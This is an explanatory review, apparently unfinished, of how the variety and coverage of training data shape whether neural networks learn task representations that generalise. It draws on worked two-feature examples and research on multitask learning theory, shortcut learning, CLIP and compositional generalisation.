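# Task representations that generalise: how varied training data shape what a model learns

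## What a task representation is and how training data shape it

A task representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a neural network encodes which task it is doing and the variables on which that task depends. A task here is a rule linking inputs to correct outputs, such as translation from English to French or one kind of medical decision. Networks learn these representations from examples, which never cover every case. The pattern may therefore capture what all cases of the task share, or only something that happened to be true of the training set. Nobody can tell which until the network meets a case where the two would lead to different outputs. Researchers disagree about what kind of training data leads to a representation that generalises to new cases, and about how to tell whether it does.

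### Representation and readout

A network can be divided into two parts. The earlier layers, called the representation map, turn an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), the activity at some inner layer. The later layers, called the readout g, turn that list into an answer, so the whole network computes g(φ(x)). Researchers choose where to divide the network, often just before the last layer because the readout is then little more than a weighted sum.

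Training changes the representation and the readout together. A loss function measures how far each answer is from the correct one, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss over the training examples. The loss depends on the representation only through these answers, so two quite different representations get the same loss if they let the readout answer every training example equally well. In that case, something other than the data must determine which one the network learns.

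In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) adopt a working standard from neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity counts as a representation only if an observer can reliably decode the information from it and intervening on it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Researchers usually test the first condition with a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on a network's internal activity to find out whether it contains a piece of information in readable form.

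A network can evidently contain information about a task without using it to produce answers. Large language models can learn in context, which means they solve a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the network's weights, so they have to form a representation of the task on the spot. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave models a few question-and-answer pairs, such as a word and its antonym. They copied the activity at the last token before the answer and inserted it while the model processed a question with no examples. The model could then do most of the tasks. Researchers call a pattern that can be transplanted this way a task vector or, in a closely related version, a function vector. The team also trained linear probes to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, using the activity at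 various points in the prompt. The probes worked at all of these points, but the transplant worked only from certain tokens, and for two counting tasks it recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) defines task representations precisely, using small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on rolls of loaded dice. Each die is a task, and its task vector is the model's average internal activity over long sequences from that die, minus the average over all the dice. When the rolls come from a die in the training set, the activity early in the sequence is a weighted mixture of these vectors, and the weights track the probability that each die produced the rolls so far. To handle a die outside the training set, the model needs other directions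 of activity, nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. These emerge only when the training set holds enough different dice, so the training data shape the geometry of the representation as well as its accuracy.

### New examples, new situations, new tasks

Suppose engineers train a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a handful of hospitals. A scan of another patient at one of those hospitals is a new example. A scan from a hospital outside the training set is a new situation, because the rule is the same but the scanner, the markings and the mix of patients differ. Detecting rib fractures would be a new task. Doing well on new examples is weak evidence of doing well in new situations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on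 scans from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the image, and based its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

Machine learning models are usually tested on a random portion of the data held out from training, which measures only how well they perform on new examples from the same distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different distribution than the training data. Calling a test out-of-distribution is not very informative without saying how the two distributions differ.

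### A worked example with two features

A model with two weights is enough to show how all this comes about. Let each input be a photograph reduced to two numbers. The relevant feature s is the animal, +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background feature b is the ground, +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The correct label is s. The model predicts

w_s·s + w_b·b

and training has to find the weights w_s and w_b. The model is so small that this sum serves as representation and answer at once.

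If every cow in a narrow training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, then b = s throughout. The prediction becomes (w_s + w_b)·s, which is correct whenever w_s + w_b = 1. Infinitely many weights therefore fit perfectly, including (1, 0), where the prediction depends only on the animal, (0, 1), where it depends only on the ground, and (3, −2), where it depends on both. Adding more photographs of the same kind, even a million, would not rule out any of these weights.

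Gradient descent nonetheless converges to a specific solution. If both weights start at zero, each example changes them by the same amount, because the two features always have the same value. The weights therefore stay equal and converge to (1/2, 1/2). *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) proves more generally that when many solutions fit a least-squares problem exactly, gradient descent from zero, with small enough steps, converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that sum is 1/2, compared with 1 for the animal-only rule. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) stresses that the solution depends on the starting point. A model that began at (0, 1) would already have zero loss, so its weights would never change.

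For a cow on sand, the model with weights (1/2, 1/2) predicts 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which favours neither class. The result is worse if the background is the stronger signal. If b takes the values +2 and −2, the same training ends at weights (1/5, 2/5), and the cow on sand scores 1/5 − 4/5 = −3/5, so the model classifies it as a camel.

Go back to b = ±1 and let the background disagree with the animal, b = −s, in a fraction p of the training examples. The average squared loss is

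(1 − p)(1 − w_s − w_b)² + p(1 − w_s + w_b)².

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, both terms are zero only if w_s + w_b = 1 and w_s − w_b = 1, so the only minimum is (w_s, w_b) = (1, 0). This minimum is the same whether one photograph in a hundred is reversed or fifty are.

The model corrects its predictions for cows on sand more slowly when p is smaller. Its prediction is u = w_s + w_b for an ordinary cow and v = w_s − w_b for a cow on sand. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the error 1 − u shrinks as e^(−4(1−p)t) and the error 1 − v as e^(−4pt), where t is the step size times the number of steps. At p = 0.01, the error for cows on sand therefore shrinks 99 times more slowly than the error for ordinary cows. A run with both weights starting at zero and p = 0.01 goes as follows.

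| Training time t | w_s | w_b | Average training loss | Prediction for a cow on sand (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 17.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.98 |

By t = 1.2 the loss has fallen by 99 per cent, and it would fall by the same amount on a random held-out set with the same one per cent of reversals. A model whose training stopped there would be nearly useless on cows in the desert. With p = 0.5, by contrast, the background weight stays at zero throughout. Among the solutions that fit the data, training determines which ones the model reaches and when.

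### From two weights to networks

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same four kinds of photograph under the usual classification losses, where the lag lasts longer. A linear classifier trained indefinitely eventually ignores the background, as long as some exceptions exist. Any real run stops earlier, and the background's contribution relative to the animal's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. It shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In the first steps, all examples affect the weights about equally, so the majority increases the background weight. The gradients then shrink as the classifier fits the examples, so later training reduces that weight only slowly.

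To see whether networks do this too, they built image sets in which every picture appeared twice, once with an added cue that matched its label and once with a cue that did not. They then duplicated the matching pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no information about what separates the classes, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set depended more on the cue. A second mechanism also leads networks to rely on such cues, and more training does not remove it. Gradient descent tends towards small weights, but in real image data, separating more pictures takes larger ones. A classifier can keep its weights small by using the background for the majority of pictures and the picture's content for the few exceptions.

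The two-weight model also underestimates how long a spurious feature persists. Its background weight fades away, but *Complexity Matters* (2024) found in experiments that networks retain the spurious feature even after they have fully learned the relevant one. They also learn the relevant feature more slowly when the spurious one is simpler or more strongly correlated. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified model of a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training.

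The order in which a network learns features also affects how it represents them. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to classify two features of its input independently, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). It classified both correctly on every held-out case. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in activity and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the underlying experiments, found a similar bias depending on how common a feature was in the dataset. Two networks that give identical answers may therefore organise their activity quite differently because of the order and frequency of what they saw in training.

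### Shortcuts, coverage and task diversity

The ground in the cow example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training set but is not what the task depends on. Geirhos and colleagues used the word in 2020 to group failures that researchers had reported under many names. As a toy example, they trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the positions varied. A network could use shape, location or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) to classify both the training images and a random held-out set, so only tests under changed conditions can show which it uses. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position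 in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut, so what a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its data. They also doubt that larger datasets alone help, since datasets orders of magnitude larger still contain shortcuts.

The size of the training data is different from their coverage, which is the extent to which they contain cases like those in the test. In the cow example, p measures the coverage of reversed backgrounds, and adding more cows on grass increases the size but leaves p at zero.

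Task diversity is a looser term for how varied the training tasks are. People use it for at least three things: the number of tasks, their spread, and differences in kind. In linear regression, a task is one vector of weights linking inputs to outputs. A thousand vectors that point in nearly the same direction have less spread than ten that point in very different directions. Adding sorting or translation would make the tasks differ in kind. In the cow example, the situation varied but the task stayed the same. A second task would not necessarily have helped. If it had been to name the ground, in photographs where ground and animal always match, its labels would have grouped the photographs in the same way as the animal labels, and the training set would have been just as ambiguous.

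### Origins

Since the 1990s, researchers have hoped that learning one task can improve the representation used for another. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained networks to steer along a simulated road, and trained some of them to predict eight other things from the same images as well, such as the position of the road's edges and centre line. All nine outputs used one shared hidden layer. These networks had 15 to 30 per cent lower steering error than networks trained on the same images to steer only. Caruana described the extra tasks as an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer some hypotheses over others. In this case, they made the network prefer features useful to several tasks. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analysed a learner that draws tasks at random from a pool of related ones and fits a single feature map to all of them,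 with a simple readout for each. Baxter proved that features which work on enough training tasks will probably work on new tasks from the same pool, and that the number of examples needed per task can fall as the number of tasks grows. The guarantee does not cover tasks from outside that pool.

### Four views

Researchers hold four views on what makes a representation general. Some think that training on many varied tasks pushes a network to learn the features those tasks share, which makes its representation useful for new tasks too. Others think that models generalise only within the range their training data cover, and that variety helps by widening that range. A third, more sceptical view is that a model can score well with a poor representation, even on held-out cases, so scores alone do not establish generality. A fourth is that what the examples teach, including which reasons for an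 answer they support, matters more than how varied they are.

These views differ on how many tasks a network needs before it stops memorising and starts to generalise, and on whether more training environments (simulated or real settings, each with its own rules, tools and reward) make agents and robots more capable in settings they have not seen. They also differ on how to check what a model has learned.

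## The case that many varied tasks produce a general representation

The narrow set of cow and camel photographs left infinitely many pairs of weights that fitted equally well, and only one of them ignored the ground. Advocates of multitask training want to remove the wrong solutions by adding tasks. Almost any representation that fits the data can serve a single task, but one that has to serve two hundred tasks must hold whatever they have in common, and it will then probably serve the next task too. Baxter's theorem made this argument precise for tasks drawn from a common pool. Later theoretical results show how much data a shared representation saves and which tasks the saving depends on, and experiments suggest that varied training also changes the geometry of what a network learns.

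### Pooling examples across tasks

The cleanest results concern a linear model. Suppose the input x is a list of d numbers, such as 100 laboratory values for a patient. Only k combinations of these numbers matter for any task, with k much smaller than d, perhaps because five underlying conditions account for everything the tasks ask about. A matrix B with d rows and k columns turns the input into these shared features, Bᵀx. Each task t has its own weights w_t for the features, and its labels are

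y = w_t · Bᵀx + noise.

Here Bᵀx is the representation and w_t is the readout.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse a learner that works in two stages. It starts with T training tasks and n₁ examples of each, and finds the matrix B and the T sets of weights that together fit all these examples best. It then freezes B and fits only k new weights to n₂ examples of a new task. The error on the new task, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is at most of order

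dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂

times the variance of the noise. A learner that ignores the training tasks and fits all d weights to the n₂ new examples has an error of order d/n₂.

Counting unknowns explains the formula, since the error of a least-squares fit is roughly the number of unknowns divided by the number of examples. All n₁T training examples help to estimate the dk entries of the matrix B, which contribute about dk/(n₁T) to the error. The new task's n₂ examples then only have to estimate k weights, which contribute about k/n₂. The readouts of the training tasks are also unknown, but they add only about k/n₁, which is no larger than k/n₂ if each training task has at least as many examples as the new one.

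The error depends on the number of training tasks. With d = 100, k = 5 and n₁ = n₂ = 200, and ignoring constants, learning from scratch gives an error of 100/200 = 0.5.

| Training tasks T | Error from the shared features, dk/(n₁T) | Error from the new readout, k/n₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| 40 | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 0.088 |
| 200 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

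At 200 tasks the error is about 0.04, roughly a thirteenth of what the learner would get from scratch. The exact theorem also has a logarithmic factor in the first term. In the simplest case, where inputs vary equally in all directions in every task, this factor is ln 200, or about 5.3, and raises the total error to about 0.09. The theorem also requires at least 2k training tasks, n₂ well above k and n₁ well above d, and 200 examples for 100 dimensions meets the last condition only loosely. The table shows how the error scales and doesn't predict the error of a real system.

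In the formula, T appears only in the product n₁T, so 20 tasks with 2,000 examples each do about as well as 200 tasks with 200. Earlier theory assumed that tasks are drawn at random from a pool, which is not enough to guarantee this result. Du and colleagues explain that under that assumption alone, in some cases an error of order 1/T remains however many examples each task has, because a small random sample of tasks may not represent the pool well. They get the better bound by placing conditions directly on the tasks the learner has. Once the tasks meet those conditions, their number matters only because each one adds more examples.

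### What the training tasks have to span

The most important condition is that the training tasks be diverse, and Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, give a general definition of diversity. A learner never observes the shared features, only labels that depend on them. Suppose there are five features and every training task gives the fifth a weight of zero. The fifth column of B then has no effect on any training label, so any values in that column fit the training data equally well, and more examples of the same tasks won't help. The learner will predict poorly on a new task that depends on the fifth feature.

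If a new task's weight vector has length one and is spread evenly over the five features, and the inputs have unit variance in every direction, a fifth of the signal comes from the missing feature. Du and colleagues measure error as half the squared gap, so this leaves an error of about 0.1 that neither more training data nor more examples of the new task can remove. If the noise variance is 1, that is more than twice the total error of 0.04 in the worked example.

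For their general definition of diversity, Tripuraneni and colleagues compare the true representation with any alternative the learner might end up with. They consider the alternative's average extra loss on the training tasks, with each task using its best readout, and its extra loss on the worst new task. The training tasks are diverse, with diversity parameter ν, if the worst-case extra loss is never more than the average extra loss divided by ν, plus a small allowance. A representation that does well on diverse training tasks therefore cannot do terribly on a new one. Their final bound divides the error from the training stage by ν, so less diverse tasks give a weaker guarantee.

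In the linear model, training tasks are diverse when their weight vectors spread across all directions, and ν depends on the average squared weight in the direction with the least. For vectors of length one spread evenly over five dimensions, this average is 1/5. For a thousand vectors that all point almost the same way, it is close to zero. If the tasks give no weight to some direction, it is exactly zero and the bound provides no guarantee.

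The same theorems guarantee much less in new situations. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs. Du and colleagues allow the distributions to differ, but their linear result requires the training tasks' inputs to vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. A hospital with an unfamiliar scanner could violate either condition. Both papers also assume that one representation suits all the tasks, new and old, and that the learner finds the best fit to its training data. Some guarantees are narrower still. In one example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, each task applies its own curve to a single shared feature, and the guarantee covers only new tasks whose curve is close to a weighted average of the training curves.

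The result is strong within these limits, and Du and colleagues also prove related bounds for linear representations with many features and for networks with one hidden layer, provided that a penalty keeps the weights small. They draw a general lesson from their proofs, which is the strongest form of the multitask view. They conclude that if a method limits the complexity of what it learns and gets low test error on the training tasks, it must also get low error on the new task, because it must have learned a good representation.

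### From decisions to coordinates

Neuroscientists have studied the structure of representations, which an error bound doesn't describe, using the idea of an abstract representation. In an abstract representation, each underlying variable changes the network's activity along its own straight line, roughly at right angles to the lines for the other variables. If ripeness has its own direction, a linear readout that has learned to tell ripe bananas from unripe ones will also work for mangoes. The related term "disentangled" is used to emphasise the right angles, which keep one variable from interfering with the readout of another.

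Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that networks can develop abstract representations without being explicitly trained to. They trained feedforward networks, which process each input in a single pass, on several classification tasks at once. The tasks all depended on the same underlying variables, and the inputs contained no noise. The resulting representations counted as abstract because they passed a test of generalisation, in which a linear regression fitted to recover the variables from the network's activity for one region of inputs must also work for another.

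*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that this outcome is unavoidable under certain assumptions. The paper models the state of the world as a point with D coordinates. The network receives a series of noisy observations of the point, scrambled by a nonlinear function that never maps two different points to the same observation. For each task, a flat boundary divides the space in two, and the network must give the probability that the point lies on one side. An optimal network gives the right probability for every task.

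The proof converts probabilities back into positions. Suppose D = 2, and the two tasks are to decide whether the first coordinate is above zero and whether the second is. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the network has seen four observations, so their average has a standard error of 0.2/√4 = 0.1. If the network gives a probability of 84 per cent for the first task, its estimate of the first coordinate must lie one standard error above the boundary, at 0.10. A probability of 31 per cent for the second task puts the second coordinate half a standard error below its boundary, at −0.05, so the estimated point is (0.10, −0.05). In general, each probability gives the distance to one boundary, and D boundaries in independent directions give enough equations to solve for all D coordinates.

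Because the network computes its answers from its internal state, that state must contain the coordinates. They are also easy to read, because they are an approximately linear function of the internal state. The network's output layer passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve that is almost the same as the curve relating distance to probability, so the two nearly cancel. If the boundaries are random and far outnumber the coordinates, the directions for different coordinates are also at right angles.

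The theorem needs at least D tasks whose boundaries together span all D directions, which is the same diversity condition as in the linear model. If every boundary runs parallel to the same axis, no answer depends on the coordinate along that axis, so the tasks don't require the network to represent that coordinate. The theorem also needs the noise, because without it the ideal answer is always exactly 0 or 1, which gives the side of the boundary but not the distance from it. For a network that falls short of the optimum, Vafidis and colleagues show that the error in the recovered coordinates shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks, but only if the network's mistakes on different tasks are independent and average out to zero. A shortcut that biases the network's answers in the same direction on many tasks would break that assumption.

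They tested the predictions on recurrent networks, which update an internal state as each observation arrives, and on small transformers. In the two-dimensional case, they froze a trained recurrent network and fitted a linear decoder to its activity for points in three quadrants of the space. In the fourth quadrant, the decoder explained 96 per cent of the variance in the coordinates (median of five networks), against 97 per cent when fitted on all four. With more dimensions, networks trained on fewer tasks than coordinates did badly. Those trained on at least as many did much better, and the transformers among them were almost perfect. The number of tasks therefore had to grow only in proportion to the number of variables, rather than exponentially. Stronger noise during training also helped, enough for a network trained on about 3 tasks to match one trained on about 12.

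These tests support the claim about geometry better than a claim about unfamiliar inputs. The decoder was not trained on the fourth quadrant, but the network was trained on points from the whole space. The experiment therefore shows that the network's representation has the same layout everywhere it was trained, but not what happens outside that space.

### Whether variety does something that volume cannot

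The theorems apply to learners that find the best solution, which real networks trained by gradient descent may not reach. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) varied the diversity of the training data, but not its amount, to see how diversity affects the features a network learns. They trained small four-layer transformers on artificial text made from 100 facts and 10 templates. A fact is a pair of tokens in which the first determines the second, like a country and its capital. A template specifies the filler tokens around the fact, the statistical rule that generates them, and the two positions where the fact's tokens go. They trained the models on each fact in one to nine of the templates, then tested them on it in the rest.

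This experiment varied the situations in which each fact appeared, rather than the kind of task. Every fact and every template appeared about equally often at all diversity levels, and only the range of combinations changed.

All the models eventually learned the facts in the templates where they had seen them. Models trained on each fact in only one or two templates often failed to recall it in new ones, and how badly they failed depended on what differed between templates. If the fact's position varied, recall failed and further training did not fix it. If the fact always appeared in the same two positions, low diversity delayed recall only slightly, because the models could rely on position, but their predictions of the filler tokens became worse.

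Behnia and colleagues then tested which part of the model low-diversity training had damaged. They took a model trained at the lowest diversity level, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch on highly diverse data. Performance in new templates barely improved. When they instead kept the features of a high-diversity model and retrained only the last layer on low-diversity data, the model generalised perfectly. The low-diversity data had therefore damaged the first model's representation as well as its last layer. Such data could also degrade good features. When the researchers continued training the whole high-diversity model on low-diversity data, its performance in new templates fell.

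At every level of diversity, there is a solution that generalises and fits the training data perfectly, as the animal-only rule did in the cow example. Diversity affects whether gradient descent finds that solution. However, models learned the facts more slowly when each fact appeared in more templates. After 3,000 training steps, models trained on data of intermediate diversity did best, and those trained on the most diverse data caught up only later. A developer who compares datasets after a short run could therefore pick the wrong one.

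Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, varied the number of tasks using real data. A tabular foundation model is a transformer that learns in context from labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of other rows. Developers usually train these models on huge collections of tables. Shaheen and colleagues trained 88 models from scratch, each on a single table, and tested them on 107 other datasets. One model, trained only on images of handwritten digits laid out as a table, predicted house prices in California well. Another, trained on data about colleges, performed nearly as well as a random forest, a standard method that fits each test dataset directly.

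One table can do this because it contains many tasks. The training procedure repeatedly picks one column as the target and some of the others as inputs. A table with 10 columns allows about 5,000 such choices, and one with 20 columns allows about 10 million. This suggests that columns should matter much more than rows, and the number of columns was by far the best predictor of how well a table served for training, while the number of rows predicted almost nothing. When Shaheen and colleagues removed about 70 per cent of the columns from the college table, performance fell to around the level of a linear model, but it stayed close to that of the random forest when they removed more than 70 per cent of the rows.

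A table with more columns provides richer data as well as more possible tasks, so another experiment kept the whole table and limited only how many of those tasks the model could train on. Models trained on 5 tasks were barely better than guessing on new datasets, while those trained on tens of thousands were good. This held for every table tested this way. The experiment separates the number of tasks from the amount of data, but not from the variety of tasks, because 5 tasks have at most 5 different target columns and a larger set soon includes every column as a target.

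In the linear model, by contrast, extra examples were as good as extra tasks. The difference probably comes from what each model has to learn. The linear learner needs a fixed set of features, and every example from every task helps to estimate them. A tabular model has to learn how to learn from a prompt, so a whole task serves as one example of the thing it is practising. More rows from a familiar task give it more practice at that task alone. (Other experiments find a threshold in the number of tasks, below which models mostly memorise the ones they trained on.)

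Shaheen and colleagues think that the skill is retrieval, in which the model finds labelled rows similar to the new one and combines their labels. They gave each of the 88 models a prompt that already contained the rows it had to label, along with their labels. The models that were better at recovering those labels were also better at labelling new rows, with a correlation of 0.89. Training on a table from the same field as the test data gave no advantage. If they are right, training on many tasks taught these models a general way of comparing examples and hardly anything about particular subjects, such as house prices. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute.

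Their results with a larger collection of 1,732 datasets also suggest that selecting training data too strictly can hurt performance. Keeping only the 607 datasets with at least 30 columns, which looks sensible given the earlier findings, lowered the average score from 0.904 to 0.893. The tables with fewer columns evidently contained kinds of tasks that the others lacked. Removing exact duplicate datasets made no difference. Removing nearly empty or redundant columns within each table raised the average slightly, to as much as 0.910.

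### Convergence between models

If only a few representations suit many tasks at once, two models trained on different tasks should end up with similar ones. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested this in a world with known geometry, the map positions of 5,075 real cities. It trained small transformers without the coordinates, using only arbitrary city numbers and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or whether the line between one pair crosses the line between another.

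Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Distance training produced thread-like structures, while angle training produced a smooth sheet. Park compared the models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. CKA was much higher between models trained on two tasks each, even when they had no task in common. For models trained on two or three tasks, it levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. Most single-task models also answered their questions accurately, so accuracy alone cannot explain why the multitask models became alike. Models could not learn the line-crossing task on its own but learned it alongside any one of the others, which also suggests that the tasks shared something useful.

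Park then tested whether the model trained on all seven tasks, whose representation plainly showed a map of the world, could add new cities to that map. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, named them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them, mixed with the original data to prevent forgetting. If the model used one map for everything, it should place the new cities on it and then answer all seven kinds of question about them. Fine-tuning on angles did improve its answers to every kind of question, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use the new cities only for distances.

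Park fine-tuned the model on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do about as well as the better of its two tasks, but pairs that included distance questions often did worse. A linear probe trained to read coordinates from ordinary cities also made errors nearly ten times larger on Atlantis after fine-tuning on these pairs than after fine-tuning on others. A model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so its mid-ocean location doesn't explain the errors. Models trained only on distance had also least resembled the other single-task models, and Park calls such tasks divergent. The link between divergence and harm is a correlation in small models of one architecture, and its cause is unknown. Still, it counts against the simple multitask view that an additional task can only help. Training on many tasks produced a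 common map, but later training on one of those same tasks could store new facts outside it.

The boldest version of this view extends convergence to neural networks in general. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on diverse data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their architectures differ and when some process images and others text. One mechanism it suggests is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so the more general a model's abilities, the fewer representations it could have.

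That mechanism is partly a matter of logic. Any representation that suits ten tasks also suits the first five, so adding tasks can never enlarge the set of suitable representations. But it doesn't always shrink the set either. In the cow example, adding the task of naming the ground left it unchanged. Vafidis and colleagues therefore attribute convergence to how diverse and comprehensive the tasks are, and expect it among learners whose tasks together span the underlying variables. Their theorem supports the hypothesis when that condition holds, but the condition is hard to check for a language model because the underlying variables are unknown.

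The evidence from trained networks is also partial. Park describes the city experiments as a test of the task mechanism alone, since they involve one architecture and one kind of data. The tabular models offer some independent support. Shaheen and colleagues compared 52 models, each trained on a different table, by which rows of a prompt they attended to. Pairs of strong models had an average similarity of 0.50, against 0.29 for pairs of weak ones. However, the models converged on a method of comparing rows, which is far from a common model of reality.

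Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than it may seem. Models whose training data contain the same shortcut could converge on that shortcut, and critics of the hypothesis argue that a network can perform well with a fractured representation. In Park's experiments, comparison with the true coordinates could confirm that the models had converged on the map, but most of what large models learn has no known correct representation to compare against.

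## The case that models generalise only as far as their training data reach

Similar cases in the training data may explain why a model passes a test that looks unfamiliar, and this is a simpler explanation than a general representation. Researchers can test it by removing one kind of case from the training data while keeping the amount of data the same. If the explanation is right, the model's apparent ability to generalise to that kind should largely disappear.

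### Photographs without drawings

Image classifiers trained on photographs used to do badly on sketches, paintings and cartoons of the same objects. CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with their captions, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web and did well on drawings too. The web is full of drawings of dogs, so CLIP may have recognised drawn dogs because it had trained on similar drawings, rather than because varied photographs had taught it what a dog looks like in any style.

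*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated the two explanations by removing all drawings, paintings and similar images from the training data. Earlier work had removed only near-copies of the test images, and CLIP still did well, but about 11 million or more of these images remained in that training set. The team called them renditions, defined roughly as images with flat or simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that sort photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers to be right about 98 per cent of the time when assigning an image to a category, and discarded the doubtful images. This left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, since several contained at least 5 per cent of the wrong kind of image.

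They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of equal size.

| Training set (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the training photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one percentage point. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples, and this ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

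The models did learn something about drawings from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8 per cent is well above chance, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP does generalise across styles, but much less than researchers had assumed. They expect the same at larger scales and for other kinds of image. The stable ratio supports their expectation about scale, though commercial datasets are far larger than theirs. Their study did not test other kinds of image.

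### New combinations of familiar attributes

Leaving out all drawings removes a whole region of the data. A less demanding test would show a model every colour and every shape, and leave out only some of the pairings. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) arranged two attributes, each with n values, in a grid of n² combinations. They trained a network to name both attributes using k combinations for each value, then tested it on the rest.

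With n = 3 and k = 1, quadrupling the number of training images did little to improve accuracy on unseen combinations, which remained 60 to 80 per cent lower than on seen ones. But if each colour occurs with only one shape, a network can't tell the two attributes apart, as with ground and animal in the cow example, so we can't learn much about networks from this result.

The results for k = 2 are more informative, because the shape can no longer be identified from colour alone. The networks still had nearly perfect accuracy on seen combinations and much lower accuracy on unseen ones. For coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit dropped by about 78 per cent. Accuracy dropped much less for other attributes, and by only about 3 per cent for the orientation of a shape. Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network using its test results, which should have made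 the drops smaller.

Performance improved when the training set covered more of the grid. With fewer than about 10 per cent of the combinations, the networks were guessing on the unseen ones. Between 25 and 75 per cent, a linear probe could read both attributes perfectly from the network's activity, but the network itself got only 60 to 80 per cent of unseen cases right. Above 75 per cent, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on most of the datasets, and the representation had become close to additive:

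u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square).

Here u is the network's internal activity for an image. Additivity makes new combinations easy. Suppose the network has seen red squares, red circles and blue circles. The change from a red circle to a red square equals the change from a blue circle to a blue square, so

u(blue, square) = u(blue, circle) + u(red, square) − u(red, circle).

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is perfectly additive, and the vectors for the values are as independent as possible, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. But their networks developed such a representation only when trained on about 75 of the 100.

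This experiment therefore supports both sides. Wide coverage produced the kind of straight-line geometry that multitask theory predicts, and that geometry worked for combinations outside the training set. However, those combinations were surrounded by ones the model had trained on, and the geometry was weak or absent when coverage was poor. Large pretrained models have this geometry only in part. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINOv2, another widely used image model, by assuming additivity and using two combinations per value. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for some attributes and far lower for others. Gaps in web data may be part of the reason. In the public dataset they examined, most adjective-noun pairs never occur, and even plausible ones such as "melted apple" are rare or missing.

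### Tasks from part of a sphere

In image experiments, researchers can't measure precisely how far a test case lies from the training data. Linear regression makes this possible, because each task is a weight vector and the angle between two vectors measures how much the tasks differ. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used this angle to test transformers that learn in context. Each prompt contained up to 50 input-output pairs generated by one weight vector, and the model had to predict the next output.

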